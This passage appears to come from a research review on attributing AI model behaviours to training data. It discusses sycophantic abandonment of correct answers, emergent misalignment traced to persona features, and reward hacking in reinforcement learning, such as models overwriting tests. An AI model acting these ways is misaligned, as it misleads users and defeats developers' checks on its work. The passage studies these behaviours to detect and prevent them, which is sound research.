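The same methods mostly failed on broad habits the model acquired during ordinary fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee removed the 10% or 25% of documents that each method ranked highest for a habit, which generally worked no better than removing random documents. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents paired "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model validate feelings less often. Even deleting all bold formatting from the training documents did not reduce the model's use of it.

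Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Filtering reduced it, and adding the top-ranked documents to a training set of only coding problems brought it back. Many of the other habits appeared after training on coding problems alone, so Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly brought out an assistant persona that the model had already learned.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a behavior that matters more for safety, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. In OLMo-3-7B, the rate of this behavior rose from 12% to 32% after training on about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses that contained no clear examples of it. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an activation-based attribution method ranked highest did not lower the rate, although the same method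 had worked on a different behavior. About 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the data, were enough to produce the full effect.

The cause was easier to find by looking at the data source. In much of the dataset, a more sycophantic model had written the preferred responses and a less sycophantic one the rejected responses. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels cut it to 0.6%. Every pair could therefore have a leave-one-out effect near zero even though the choice of source determined the outcome. The later reinforcement learning stage left the rate roughly unchanged, so a search through its episodes would have missed the cause.

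On-policy training could also spread a behavior's cause across many episodes if the reward model slightly preferred agreeable answers. In groups where the responses otherwise tied, GRPO would turn that slight preference into a full-sized update, as it does with a small bonus. No single episode or token would account for the behavior, so the positive token-level result in BehaviorTrace offers little help. A developer would learn more by retraining with a corrected reward model than by ranking episodes.

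Internal features might offer another way to trace such dispositions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features whose activation made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time. They traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. The steering experiments show that the features can cause misbehavior, but showing that the documents created the features would require retraining without those documents.

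The most encouraging result for reinforcement learning itself concerns prompts. In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how likely the policy is to solve, hack or fail each prompt. It samples simulated outcomes and uses them to update the probabilities for all the prompts. An early hack on one prompt can therefore change what the policy later does on others, a sampling effect that gradient scores leave out.

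After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. It also identified high-risk prompts, and acting on its predictions delayed hacking in new training runs. But the simulator requires a reliable detector for the behavior, which developers have for overwritten tests but may not have for sycophancy.
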